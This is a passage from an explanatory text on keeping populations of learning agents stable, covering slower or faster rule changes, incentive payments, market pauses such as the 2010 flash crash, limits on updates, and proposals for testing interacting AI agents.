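Exploration can also make the outcome jump suddenly instead of oscillating. Leonardos and Piliouras found such jumps in Q-learning. For example, suppose users choose between two messaging services, A and B, each of which becomes more useful as more people join. If a share x of users choose A, A is worth 10x to each user and B is worth 8(1 − x). Most people use B at first. At a temperature of 3.1, the population can settle with 16.5% on A. At 3.3 that resting point no longer exists, and A's share climbs to about 94%. Lowering the temperature back to 3.1 doesn't reverse the change, because 95% on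 A is also a resting point at that temperature. If A's operator had built capacity for a fifth of the users, this small change in the users' software would overload the service.

### Changing the rule more slowly or quickly

An operator that cannot control the agents can change how its own rule adapts. One approach is two-timescale learning, in which one side adapts so much more slowly than the other that each can be analysed separately.

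If the rule changes more slowly than users adapt, they can settle before it changes again. With a multiplier of −0.8, a deviation falls below 5% of its original size after 14 rounds, so an operator that revises a quota every 20 rounds sees roughly how users respond to the current version. With a multiplier of −0.98, the same reduction takes about 150 rounds. If the multiplier is below −1, users never settle, even under a fixed rule, so waiting does not help. The operator therefore needs to know whether users settle and how long they take, because it has to keep a quota that may be wrong in place while it waits.

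A rule that reacts much faster than its users can make a scheme more or less stable. Economists often recommend a road charge equal to the delay that each driver imposes on the others. In the two-route model, that charge equals the driver's own delay. If drivers dislike the charge as much as the delay, they react to twice the difference between the routes whenever traffic is unbalanced. At a learning rate of 0.05, this lowers the demand at which an even split becomes unstable from 156 to 78. A charge based on average traffic over many rounds would avoid most of this effect.

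Moving capacity has the opposite effect. If the operator can open extra lanes on the busier road quickly enough to halve the difference in delay, drivers have half as much reason to switch roads and the threshold doubles to 312. The operator needs current measurements and capacity that it can move. With old measurements, it would add lanes to the road that traffic had just left.

### Paying learners to change course

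Payments can move low-regret learners from one stable outcome to a better one. Suppose ten agents use the messaging services. Service A gives each user a payoff of 1 for every agent on it, and service B gives 0.8. If all ten are on B, each gets 8. An agent that moves to A alone gets only 1, but if all ten move, each gets 10.

The operator could promise to top up the payoff of anyone on A to at least 9. An agent on A then gets at least 9 whatever the others do, while B never yields more than 8. Every round that an agent spends on B therefore adds at least 1 to its regret compared with always using A. If the agents' average regret shrinks to zero, so does the share of time they spend on B. Once at least nine agents are on A, the operator no longer has to add anything.

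The promise costs little in the long run, but the operator needs enough money for the transition. The most it would pay in any round is 20, when five agents are on each service and those on A need 4 each. Payments may also never stop completely. If each agent independently picks B 5% of the time to explore, the operator keeps paying about 0.8 per round on average.

A fixed total budget cannot guarantee success, however large it is. An agent's average regret shrinks to zero as long as its total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the total can still grow without limit. Agents could therefore pass up the whole budget, stay on B and still meet their guarantee. In practice many would move before the budget ran out, but the operator could not rely on it.

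The operator also has to know what each service is worth to the agents and see which one they use. If owners report these values themselves, they have a reason to overstate how much B is worth to them. Payments are much more expensive when the desired outcome isn't an equilibrium without them, because agents would leave as soon as the payments ended. Payments also don't stop overshooting, because an extra reward for using the quieter road makes drivers respond more strongly, much as a fast road charge does.

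### Stopping the market

If agents and rules can't be made safe in advance, an operator can interrupt them. The best-known case is the flash crash of 6 May 2010. According to a report by US market regulators that September, a large investor used a program to sell 75,000 stock-index futures, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell an amount equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

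Fast automated traders bought some of these contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. This raised trading volume, which made the program sell faster. In one 14-second period, these traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. This loop did not require learning. The automated traders contributed to the crash but did not cause it.

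An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then paused trading in the futures for five seconds. Prices stabilised when trading resumed and soon began to recover. The timing suggests that the pause helped, but nobody can tell from a single event what would have happened without it. The pause did not protect other markets, since some individual shares traded for as little as a cent in the following minutes.

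US exchanges later added pauses for individual shares, then replaced them with limits that block trades too far from a share's recent price. On 24 August 2015, these limits caused nearly 1,300 trading halts, many of them in funds that hold other shares. When a fund and the shares it holds stop and restart trading at different times, traders find it harder to judge what the fund is worth.

A pause works best against a temporary shortage of buyers or a program that reacts to its own effects. It helps less when the learners' balance point is unstable. In the two-route run with a multiplier of −2, if an operator stopped traffic and restarted it one percentage point from an even split, the swings would return to full size within about eight rounds. The pause only delays the swings unless the operator uses it to change the learning rate or the rule.

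### Limiting agents and updates

Operators can also control how many agents join and how quickly they change. Staggered updates raise the threshold in the routing model because fewer users react at once. They also give operators time to measure the effects of each stage before starting the next.

In the earlier electricity example, the multiplier doubles from −0.125 to −0.25 when automated households grow from 5% to 10% of demand. An operator that measured both values could predict the instability above 40% and stop admitting devices at 30%, where the multiplier would be −0.75. But if the devices learned to shift their use more effectively, raising their elasticity from 1 to 1.5, the multiplier at 30% would become −1.125, which is unstable. So a limit on the number of learning agents stays safe only if the operator keeps measuring how they respond.

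Limiting the size of updates can greatly reduce swings without eliminating them. In the two-route run with a = 12, if no user may change the probability of taking a route by more than five percentage points per round, traffic can still alternate, but only between 47.5% and 52.5%. The average cost is then 0.25% above the optimum, compared with 74% without the limit. The limit also slows the response to emergencies. If one route closed, moving its half of the traffic to the other would take ten rounds.

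This works because the limit applies inside the learning rule. An operator that only restricts agents' requests from outside may do worse, because the agents' estimates would keep moving while their choices lagged behind. The agents could then continue in the wrong direction after the imbalance had reversed.

### Testing populations that learn

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* argues that developers test today's AI systems in isolation even though the systems will soon interact. It recommends testing agents together, running open-ended simulations of how groups evolve, and checking how well such tests predict real deployments. To deal with destabilising dynamics, it suggests monitoring, stabilising and regulating systems of adaptive agents, and learning from financial market regulation. It also proposes new forms of documentation, restrictions on development and deployment, and liability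 for harm that several systems cause together.

Hammond and colleagues present these as promising directions, not as measures that have worked. The case for testing agents together is the strongest. Testing Orca or Cubic alone would not have revealed that their shares of a link depend on which starts first, and testing groups of four would not have shown how much worse groups of 64 did in the simulations by Willis and colleagues.

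Evidence for the other proposals is more indirect. Documentation would be useful to an operator if it covered how often a company updates its agents, how fast they learn and how much they explore, since these settings determine stability in the models. But companies may treat these details as trade secrets. Another proposal is what Hammond and colleagues call peer incentivisation, in which agents would reward one another for behaviour that helps the group. Hammond and colleagues list extending it to the most advanced AI models as future work. Peer incentivisation would also have to avoid helping bidders collude against a seller.

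Operators could already run a simple stability test. Suppose an operator shifts traffic by two percentage points from an even split and then sees deviations of −1.6, +1.3 and −1.0 points. Each deviation is about −0.8 times the last, so the system recovers and might appear safe. In the two-route model with perfect memory, however, a multiplier of −0.8 means that a is 7.2. The balance becomes unstable when a reaches 8, which would take an increase in demand of only about 11%.

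Such a test should therefore include higher demand than today's, and the agents must keep learning while it runs. It must also run long enough to catch late changes in behaviour, since the two Q-learners described earlier cooperated for about two million steps before they began to oscillate. Recording their value estimates as well as their choices could have shown sooner that the learners were still changing.
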